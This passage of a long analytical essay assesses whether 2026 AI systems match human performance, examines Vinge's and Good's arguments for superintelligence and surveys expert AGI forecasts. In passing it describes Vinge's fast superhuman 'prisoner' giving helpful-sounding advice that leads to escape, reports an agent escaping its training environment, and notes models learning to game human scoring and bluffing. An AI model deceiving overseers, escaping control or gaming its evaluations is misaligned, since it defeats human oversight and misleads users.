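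Results from actual workplaces are similar. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised unmatched speed, accuracy and judgment in "the most demanding professional work". The research group Epoch AI then tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*). None of the models, which included Astra's successor and Anthropic's best public model, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is only one employer, and its work is unusually demanding for a machine because its product is research.

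Ethan Mollick, a business professor with early access to Astra, gave a more favourable account. He reported that it could work on one project for days, and had it build a virtual Library of Alexandria with readable scrolls. An essay in Huxiu notes that nearly all such examples come from people with early access or ties to OpenAI. The same essay describes a small shop in San Francisco run by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months.

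### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Chen and colleagues treated false statements by LLMs as no worse than human false memories. A commenter on Daily Nous argued that, unlike LLMs, a philosophy professor can usually say in advance which questions are outside their expertise, so listeners know when to be careful.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this by giving models difficult factual questions and counting how often they guess when they can't answer correctly. It reported in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of those questions. "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", from late October, gave figures of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

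Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the remaining 40 and leaves the rest unanswered. That makes about 24 false answers, or 28 percent of all the answers it gives. The second guesses wrongly on only 4 percent of the 40, so fewer than 3 percent of its answers are false, and it is the only one safe to rely on even though both models know the same amount.

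The differences between companies' models also suggest that guessing is not inherent to language models. A developer can train a model to answer "I don't know", and Google evidently has. The best models may well bluff less often than people, though the test doesn't measure how often people bluff.

### Learning on the job

A new employee gets much better over the first year, but an LLM normally stops learning when its training ends. It can use whatever is in the current conversation, and engineers can let it write notes for later, but the network stays the same. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the test that Hendrycks and his colleagues designed. Astra invented a compact notation for keeping track of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but an essay in Huxiu points out that it did not keep the notation after use and had to start again. The essay also reports a finding by Google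 DeepMind researchers that leading models surpass most people at mathematics and remembering facts but lag behind them in learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and reading social situations.

One reader of Daily Nous compared LLMs to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that largely prevents people from forming new memories. Such patients can still reason and converse, and few people would say that they lack general intelligence. The comparison is good, but it only partly supports Chen and colleagues. It shows that intelligence can survive without new memories, but it doesn't show that performance can, because most of these patients can't hold an ordinary job without a great deal of support.

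Researchers call the missing ability *continual learning*. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists it as one of six gaps, along with hierarchical planning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. The list is sensible, but the accompanying claim that LLMs have made no progress on any of the six is unreasonable. A model is generalizing when it works out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people.

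### How much data a child needs

LLMs also need far more text than children do. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for training models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The model was trained on more than 100,000 times as many.

Chen and colleagues answered that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. Elisa Freschi replied on Daily Nous that a gap this large suggests a difference in kind, with children recognizing patterns and LLMs relying on sheer quantity.

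The ratio depends on what counts as data. Yann LeCun has argued that a child takes in an enormous amount of data through the eyes. If each of the 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves carries one byte per second, 16,000 waking hours in the first four years come to about 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than all of Llama's training text. But blind children also learn to talk, so vision can't explain most of the difference in language learning, and children clearly do something with words that current training methods don't.

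The reply about chess masters is correct for performance equivalence, which concerns what a machine can do and not how long it took to learn. It is wrong if intelligence is efficient learning, as Chollet defines it. Needing a lot of data also affects performance where little is available, as with the customs of one office or a disease with forty known patients. Models can learn a good deal from a few examples in a conversation, but they lose it when the conversation ends unless someone saves it.

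### Which kinds of equivalence machines have reached

The table gives a verdict for each sense of performance equivalence as of December 2026.

| Sense of performance equivalence | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conversing and answering questions across many fields, about as well as an educated adult | Met | Breadth that no individual person has |
| Research in mathematics at the level of the best people | Met, mostly by unreleased models | The proofs of August to November |
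| Software tasks of a day or more, at even odds | Met | METR's figures since February |
| The same tasks with the reliability most employers want | Not met | The steep fall between 50 and 80 percent |
| Learning a job over months | Not met | Networks that stay fixed after training |
| A whole professional job to an employee's standard | Not met where tested | Epoch's trial of six models |
| Judgment where nobody can check the answer quickly | Disputed | Weak results on few tests, with no agreed way to score them |
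| Recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge | Depends on the model | Guessing rates from 4 to 59 percent |

Chen and colleagues were therefore right about breadth and depth, and the mathematical results of the following months made their case much stronger than it was in February. But they started from a definition that requires a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and the systems of 2026 still don't meet it. They fail at some tasks that nearly every working adult manages, and their ability to prove theorems doesn't make up for those failures.

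## From human-level to superhuman machines: Vinge's next step

Vinge wrote that if machines can equal human intelligence, there is "little doubt" that more intelligent beings can follow shortly afterwards. He gave this inference only one sentence in a parenthesis, but his first route to the Singularity depends on it.

### Why machines would not stop at the human level

Nothing in physics makes human intelligence a maximum. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Engineers face other limits, but not those of the human brain. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, over a million times slower than signals in a computer.

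A mind in a computer would also think faster on faster chips. A company that had trained one machine to match its best engineer could run thousands of copies as soon as it had the hardware.

The best-known reason comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes. Chalmers quotes Good's argument from 1965, which runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
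2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.

Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good started with a machine far more intelligent than people, while Vinge started with one that only equals them. A machine exactly as good as a human engineer adds one more engineer to the millions who already exist. Going beyond human level requires a machine that is faster, exists in many copies, or comes from a method that people can extend.

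### The same mind, only faster

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhumanity, and the difference affects how much each of these can achieve. **Weak superhumanity** is a human-equivalent mind running at higher speed, and **strong superhumanity** is a mind of better quality. Vinge introduced the terms while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. The prisoner would live through a year of thought every 32 seconds, which would leave ample time to devise advice that sounded helpful but led to escape.

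To show that greater intelligence takes more than speed, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. He evidently thought it would not, unless someone also rewired it.

Once a machine equals human intelligence, weak superhumanity follows fairly easily, since it takes only better hardware or a more efficient program. Better hardware alone wouldn't produce strong superhumanity, but a large group of fast, human-level machine researchers might discover how to build a better mind. People might also do so without the machines' help, but more slowly.

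### Chalmers's premise about the method

Chalmers made the inference explicit. He used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument for the step from human-level AI to AI+ was:

1. If there is human-level AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If the method is extendible, people will be able to extend it soon afterwards.
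3. Extending it will produce AI+.
4. So if there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards, unless something prevents it.

An **extendible method** is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. "Soon" can mean decades here. The first premise is less trivial than it looks because sexual reproduction, the usual way of producing human intelligence, is not extendible. Chalmers remarked that better sex does not make babies geniuses. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, as The New Atlantis (2009) noted in its report of an earlier talk by Chalmers. Making an accurate emulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original brain. Running it faster would give weak superhumanity, but improving the quality of its intelligence would require another method.

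Ordinary software is a better candidate. *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, points out that all known software seems improvable. Large language models fit the premise well, since developers have for years made them more capable with bigger networks, more data, more computing and better training methods. Vinge's "little doubt" would have been much harder to defend if his machines had come from emulation.

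### Diminishing returns

Chalmers's argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ assumed that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. If every generation is 10 percent better at design than the one before, the fiftieth is more than 100 times better than the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the total improvement never reaches 22 percent.

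A simple model from the economics of research shows what the outcome depends on. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, and suppose AI systems do all the research on it, so that research effort grows in proportion to *A*. Suppose also that improvements get harder to find, so that whenever *A* doubles, the next 1 percent improvement takes 2ᵝ times as much effort. The growth rate of *A* is then

*g* = *cA*^(1 − β),

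where *c* is a constant. If β is less than 1, progress speeds up as the software improves. If β equals 1, growth stays at a steady percentage, and if β is greater than 1, it slows down. METR's *Notes* describe a paper from July 2026 that models the same question, whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Nobody knows β precisely for the research that matters, so Good's explosion remains a possibility and not a consequence of equivalence.

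Diminishing returns are a much weaker objection to Vinge's parenthetical claim, which is only that more intelligent beings could follow. A machine 20 percent better than the best human designer would be such a being.

### Experiments that take real time

A fast mind still has to wait for results. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a research project and a machine does that part *s* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

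1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

A computer doing biology would still have to wait for cells to divide. If waiting for experiments takes up half the time in a research project, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed.

Vinge's comparison with evolution partly answers this. Natural selection has to try out each change in the world, but people can imagine the results of a change, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines could go further by running more simulations and choosing better experiments. But a simulation can show only what follows from the knowledge people put into it, so biology and medicine would still need experiments.

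Mathematics needs no experiments, which may be one reason AI advanced so quickly there. AI research is an intermediate case because it needs experiments, but they are computations. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three or four months. Researchers can try many ideas on small models first, and the results often predict how a large one will turn out. This shortens the wait but makes progress depend on the supply of chips, which machines can't increase just by thinking faster.

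### Can a machine outgrow its human data?

LLMs learn mostly from what people have written, but even text prediction doesn't in principle limit them to about the writers' level. Someone who writes up an experiment only has to report the result, while a model that predicts the report word by word has to anticipate that result. A model also learns from chemists, lawyers and programmers at once, and can combine what they know.

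Trial and error is a clearer way past human data. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Developers now train LLMs by **reinforcement learning**, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that language models can go beyond what people had worked out.

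This answer holds only where a computer can score the attempts reliably and with little computation. If human judges do the scoring, the model may learn to earn high scores without surpassing them. The objection therefore still has some force in areas such as management or philosophy.

### Vinge's order of events

Machines have surpassed people in one field after another while remaining behind in others, whereas Vinge wrote as if they would first equal people and then surpass them. Pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic decades before any machine could hold a conversation, and the best systems of 2026 do mathematics at the highest level but can't learn a job over several months as a new employee does. Musser, like the DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI", treats level of performance and generality as separate dimensions, and adds that the first language models were the calculator's opposite,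 general but not very good at anything.

There was therefore no single moment when machines equalled people from which to count Vinge's "shortly thereafter". Starting the count only when a machine matched people in everything would also be a mistake, because by then it would already be far ahead in most things.

Good's argument doesn't depend on such a moment. It requires only one of the abilities in his definition, designing better machines, which a system could have without being able to make coffee. The process can also start gradually. If AI does 80 percent of research work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes five times faster, by the same formula as for experiments. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

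### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Evidence about individual programmers has changed quickly. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, recall that METR's trial of early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced developers 20 percent slower. They began a larger trial that August but came to distrust its data, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some work without AI. Those who refused probably expected the most help from AI, so the trial would understate its benefit.

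By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this figure implies that coding agents had only somewhat more than doubled what individual researchers get done. Before the November data appeared, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to produce a large acceleration.

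The November data come from OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of **pretraining loss**, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. A model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to the actual next word, "chocolate". If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gives to the *i*-th word or piece of a word in a text with *N* of them, the loss is

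*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A perfect predictor would score 0, and one that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one half would score 0.69. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability (geometric mean) given to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for that model.

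In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the method used to fit the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

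This change is striking, but loss is an incomplete measure of ability because it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ in loss, although they came out almost three years apart. In 2026, loss fell suddenly, but Techkoll reports that two broad indexes of capabilities show no matching break. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, a skill that can raise test scores without changing the loss.

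The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artifact of measurement. One worry is that newer models train on more code, which would inflate their scores on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that this made little difference for 19 models with downloadable weights, whose losses on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together. Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026, though less than OpenAI's.

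So the acceleration is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. The forum writer gw attributes it to human research rather than research done by AI. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem around March 2026, the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived all at once. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing used in training, which would help to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger runs.

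Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of AI capability around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that. The blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The second speed-up may just be the same advance in reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year later, though many people credited it to AI agents that write code.

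AI now does a substantial share of AI research, and some measures of progress have accelerated. Good's argument is about acceleration caused by AI, and nobody has yet shown how much of the recent acceleration that accounts for.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

The laboratories have begun to discuss what to do if the process runs too fast. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance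 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

In 1993, by Vinge's account, the field was still arguing about whether a machine could equal human intelligence. Leading developers now assume that machines can go well beyond it, and they argue about how far and how fast. They have a commercial interest in seeming close to superintelligence, but OpenAI also says that after an agent escaped from its training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

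OpenAI suggests using pretraining loss to define the limits. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offered to collaborate on shared measures but objected that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Companies held to a fixed loss could do more reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimated how much this would matter using models with downloadable weights. At a fixed loss, their capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall, so a cap on loss might at most halve the speed of progress. A company could also cheat. Ivanov's example is a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite however intelligent it was, because it gives no probability to words that contain the letter.

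Anthropic has chosen to limit the feedback loop directly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on the same day as OpenAI's proposal that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Two weeks is a small delay if a large training run takes three or four months, but it would become a much larger share of development time if each generation of models took less time to build than the last.

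## What experts have believed and forecast since the 1970s

Pollsters have asked computer scientists about human-level machines since 1972. Their polls show how the expected date has moved, but are a poor guide to how many experts think such machines will never exist, because few polls let people say so.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, knew of no survey of experts on this question between 1972 and 2005, so nobody can check Vinge's remark about "most controversy" against a count of what AI researchers believed in 1993.

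### The polls of 1972 and 2006

In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". By Muehlhauser's figures, about 27 percent expected one within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* reports 63 respondents and a median answer of 50 years, or 2022.

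The poll seems to have offered only five answers: 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. Anyone who thought machines would never equal human intelligence had to choose the last answer or skip the question, so the share who held that view could have been anywhere from zero to two fifths. Little else is known about the method, and AI Impacts, a research group that collects such forecasts, could not establish whether Michie ran the poll himself.

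The most often quoted figure is that 41 percent of voters at a 2006 conference said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The conference, AI@50, was held at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that launched the field. Audience members used wireless devices to vote on the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The organizers never published the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained some of them and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said never, which confirms the reported percentage. Another 50 said more than 50 years, and 23 expected it sooner.

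The same audience also voted that day on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and only 15 of 110 said never. If all 110 also answered the other question, at least 22 people thought that scientists would one day know enough to simulate human thought but that machines would never simulate every aspect of intelligence. A person can hold both views, for instance by counting consciousness or emotion as an aspect of intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that Muehlhauser suspected some voters took the question about every aspect of intelligence to be partly about consciousness, and that many voters were probably students. The 41 percent is therefore weak evidence of how many experts denied that machines could match human performance.

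### "Never" as a matter of probability

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed respondents about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is close to performance equivalence. Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption, and gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability that such a machine would exist. For each probability, they could tick "never" instead of giving a year.

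Of the 549 people they approached, 170 replied:

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

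The overall median is 2040 largely because attendees of a conference on building general intelligence sent 42 percent of the replies. The medians for the other three groups were eight to ten years later.

Two people (1.2 percent) answered that the chance would never reach 10 percent, seven (4.1 percent) that it would never reach 50 percent, and 28 (16.5 percent) that it would never reach 90 percent. The last answer is the weakest evidence that someone thought it impossible, since a person who expected the chance never to pass 80 percent would give it too. Only the two who ticked "never" at 10 percent were close to saying that it can't be done. In a list of research approaches, 17.8 percent of respondents also ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Most of them must have meant something milder, or they would have ticked "never" at 10 percent as well.

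Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This makes almost no difference to the median date for a 50 percent chance. For a 90 percent chance, counting the 28 "never" answers as later than every date would move the median from halfway through the dated answers, ordered from earliest to latest, to about three fifths of the way through, somewhat later than the published 2075.

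The 41 percent who answered "never" at Dartmouth and the 4 percent who did so six years later can't be compared directly, because they were answering different questions. The Dartmouth audience voted on every aspect of intelligence, while respondents to the later survey considered whether machines could do most professions as well as a typical worker.

### All tasks and all jobs

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues ran much larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 they received 352 replies, a response rate of 21 percent. They received 738 (17 percent) in 2022 and 2,778 (15 percent) in 2023, when they contacted researchers from more venues.

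They asked about two milestones. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them. The surveys gave these years for a 50 percent chance:

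| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but respondents in 2022 put it about a century later. Different people answered the two questions, so few individuals contradicted themselves. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something small and well defined, while "occupation" reminds them of surgeons or judges, whom they can't imagine replacing. The change of wording moved the date by more than any real change of opinion between the surveys did.

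The form of the question also affects the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others for the event's probability by a given year. They used both forms and combined the answers because the second tends to produce later dates.

Their method also leaves no room for "never". They fitted a curve *G*(*t*) to each person's answers, where *G*(*t*) is the probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years. The kind they chose, the gamma distribution, always approaches 100 percent in the end. To allow for a probability *q* that it never happens, they would have needed

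*P*(*t*) = (1 − *q*)*G*(*t*).

Without *q*, someone who thinks human-level AI impossible appears in the average as someone who expects it extremely late.

The drop from 2060 to 2047 is the best evidence of a real shift, because the question was the same and the two surveys were only about a year apart. ChatGPT came out between them.

### What the AAAI panel asked

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. It included a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Of the respondents, 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

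The question was about one method, although news stories often present the result as three quarters of experts doubting that AGI will come. A researcher who expects AGI by 2035 from a new kind of network would answer "unlikely", and so would one who thinks no machine will ever have it.

The answer is also hard to check against later events because "current approaches" is not clearly defined. The models of late 2026 are still first trained to predict text, but much of their ability comes from reinforcement learning, which developers were only starting to use on a large scale when the panel reported. That change could be counted as either scaling or a new method.

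### The expert panel of 2026

The newest large survey comes from a standing panel that includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April 20 to May 11. It does not report how many people answered the AGI question, but 264 experts and superforecasters completed both this survey and the panel's first one.

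The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The performance standard is demanding, but the definition leniently allows the system to cost up to five times as much as the human labour. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They also gave the year in which they expected this agreement, if it happened.

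The median expert gave a probability of 80 percent. If it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. These figures are easy to misread because the years leave out the cases in which it doesn't happen. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly

- 20 percent by 2039,
- 40 percent by 2050,
- 60 percent by 2065.

The overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. This is a rough calculation, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The remaining 20 percent includes arrival after 2100, systems that cost too much, and cases where the panel can't agree on what it is judging, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that this never happens.

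The panel may also have been slow to account for recent progress. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

### Why the dates do not form a trend

The median dates experts gave for human-level machine intelligence were 2022 (in the 1972 poll), 2040 (2012–13), 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) and 2050 (2026). The later dates given after 2013 and again after 2023 don't necessarily show that experts lost confidence, because the target changed both times. In 2012–13 the target was a machine that could match a typical human in most professions. From 2016 to 2023 it was one that could do every task, apparently including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.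 In 2026 it was one that could outperform nearly all professionals at desk work.

The choice of respondents can matter as much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes volunteers in a forecasting exercise, mostly junior AI professionals. They used the same definition as Grace and colleagues, but half expected such machines by 2030. People who think AGI is close are more likely to join such an exercise, or to work at a company trying to build it. Their views still deserve some weight. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that company insiders can see the next generation of systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

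Müller and Bostrom mention an old suspicion that forecasts cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when anyone asks. The forecast in their own survey was about 27 years away, and those in the 2023 and 2026 surveys were both 24 years away. The 2016 and 2022 forecasts were exceptions, at 45 and 38 years. But the pattern is common enough that experts who give a date about 25 years away may mean little more than "possible, but not soon".

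The polls can't show whether "never" became a less common answer, because no two of them included it as an option for the same question. By 2012, it was already a rare answer among AI researchers when they were asked about machines doing jobs.

### Vinge's dates and Platt's complaint

In 1993, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. He noted the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated indefinitely, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

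Early forecasts support Platt's point about the enthusiasts. I. J. Good, whose argument about an intelligence explosion Vinge quoted, guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he changed his estimate to 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century, and in 1970 he predicted it for about 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates have passed. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

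Some experts were less optimistic. The median answer in the 1972 poll was 50 years. Muehlhauser found that excitement peaked between 1956 and about 1973, after which few experts discussed human-level machines as likely in the next few decades. In 1977 John McCarthy estimated "five to 500 years". The record of some famous boasts is also unreliable. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

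Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware. They nearly match Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away, which put it between 2002 and 2032, counting from 1992. Vinge's early limit of 2005 held, since no machine came close before then. His thirty-year forecast failed, because the best language models still could not reliably do long arithmetic in 2023.

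Vinge will be right about 2030 only if someone creates an intelligence greater than a human's by the end of that year. Any of his four routes would count, including those that don't rely on a computer working alone. Superhuman mathematics is not enough, just as superhuman chess was not, but a machine that also closed the remaining gaps, such as the inability to learn a job over months, would qualify.

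The typical expert on the 2026 panel gave only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, and so would have bet against Vinge that spring. Yet Vinge's window has held up better than the dates Good and Minsky predicted, and it looks much more plausible now than in 2016, when the median forecast for human-level machines was three decades after the window's end.

The Singularity could also arrive after 2030 because developers or governments agree to slow down, a possibility Vinge dismissed. He wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that laws against it would only let someone else get there first. If such an agreement does cause the delay, he will have misjudged the politics, though he may still have been right about the technology.

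### The forecasts of November 2026

Several well-known forecasters moved their forecast dates earlier within a few weeks. The immediate cause was a METR report of November 5, based on three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though the evaluators would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

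The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", had already been revising its forecasts during the year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that replaces human programmers at a leading company from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, the chance of that happening so soon had been less than 4 percent. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's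 best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

They reached similar dates by extending several trends. The recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gives the second half of 2027. Anthropic's record of how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and its staff's reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because much of the data comes from one company and covers a short period. The group also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. METR's 80 percent is also a guess, and a forecast that has moved this far in three months could move back.

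Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the direction was right but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thought many people were reacting late to things Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. But in Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

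Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. AI advanced fastest on well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check. Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replied that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject as well as settle conjectures. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training method produces a better model, and it can use the method without understanding why it works. The analogy works well for small experiments, which give quick answers, but less well for ideas that only a training run of several months can test.

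In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agreed with a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what the essay described. He said present systems can't automate office work because they lack basic learning abilities. His forecast depends on automated research supplying those abilities.

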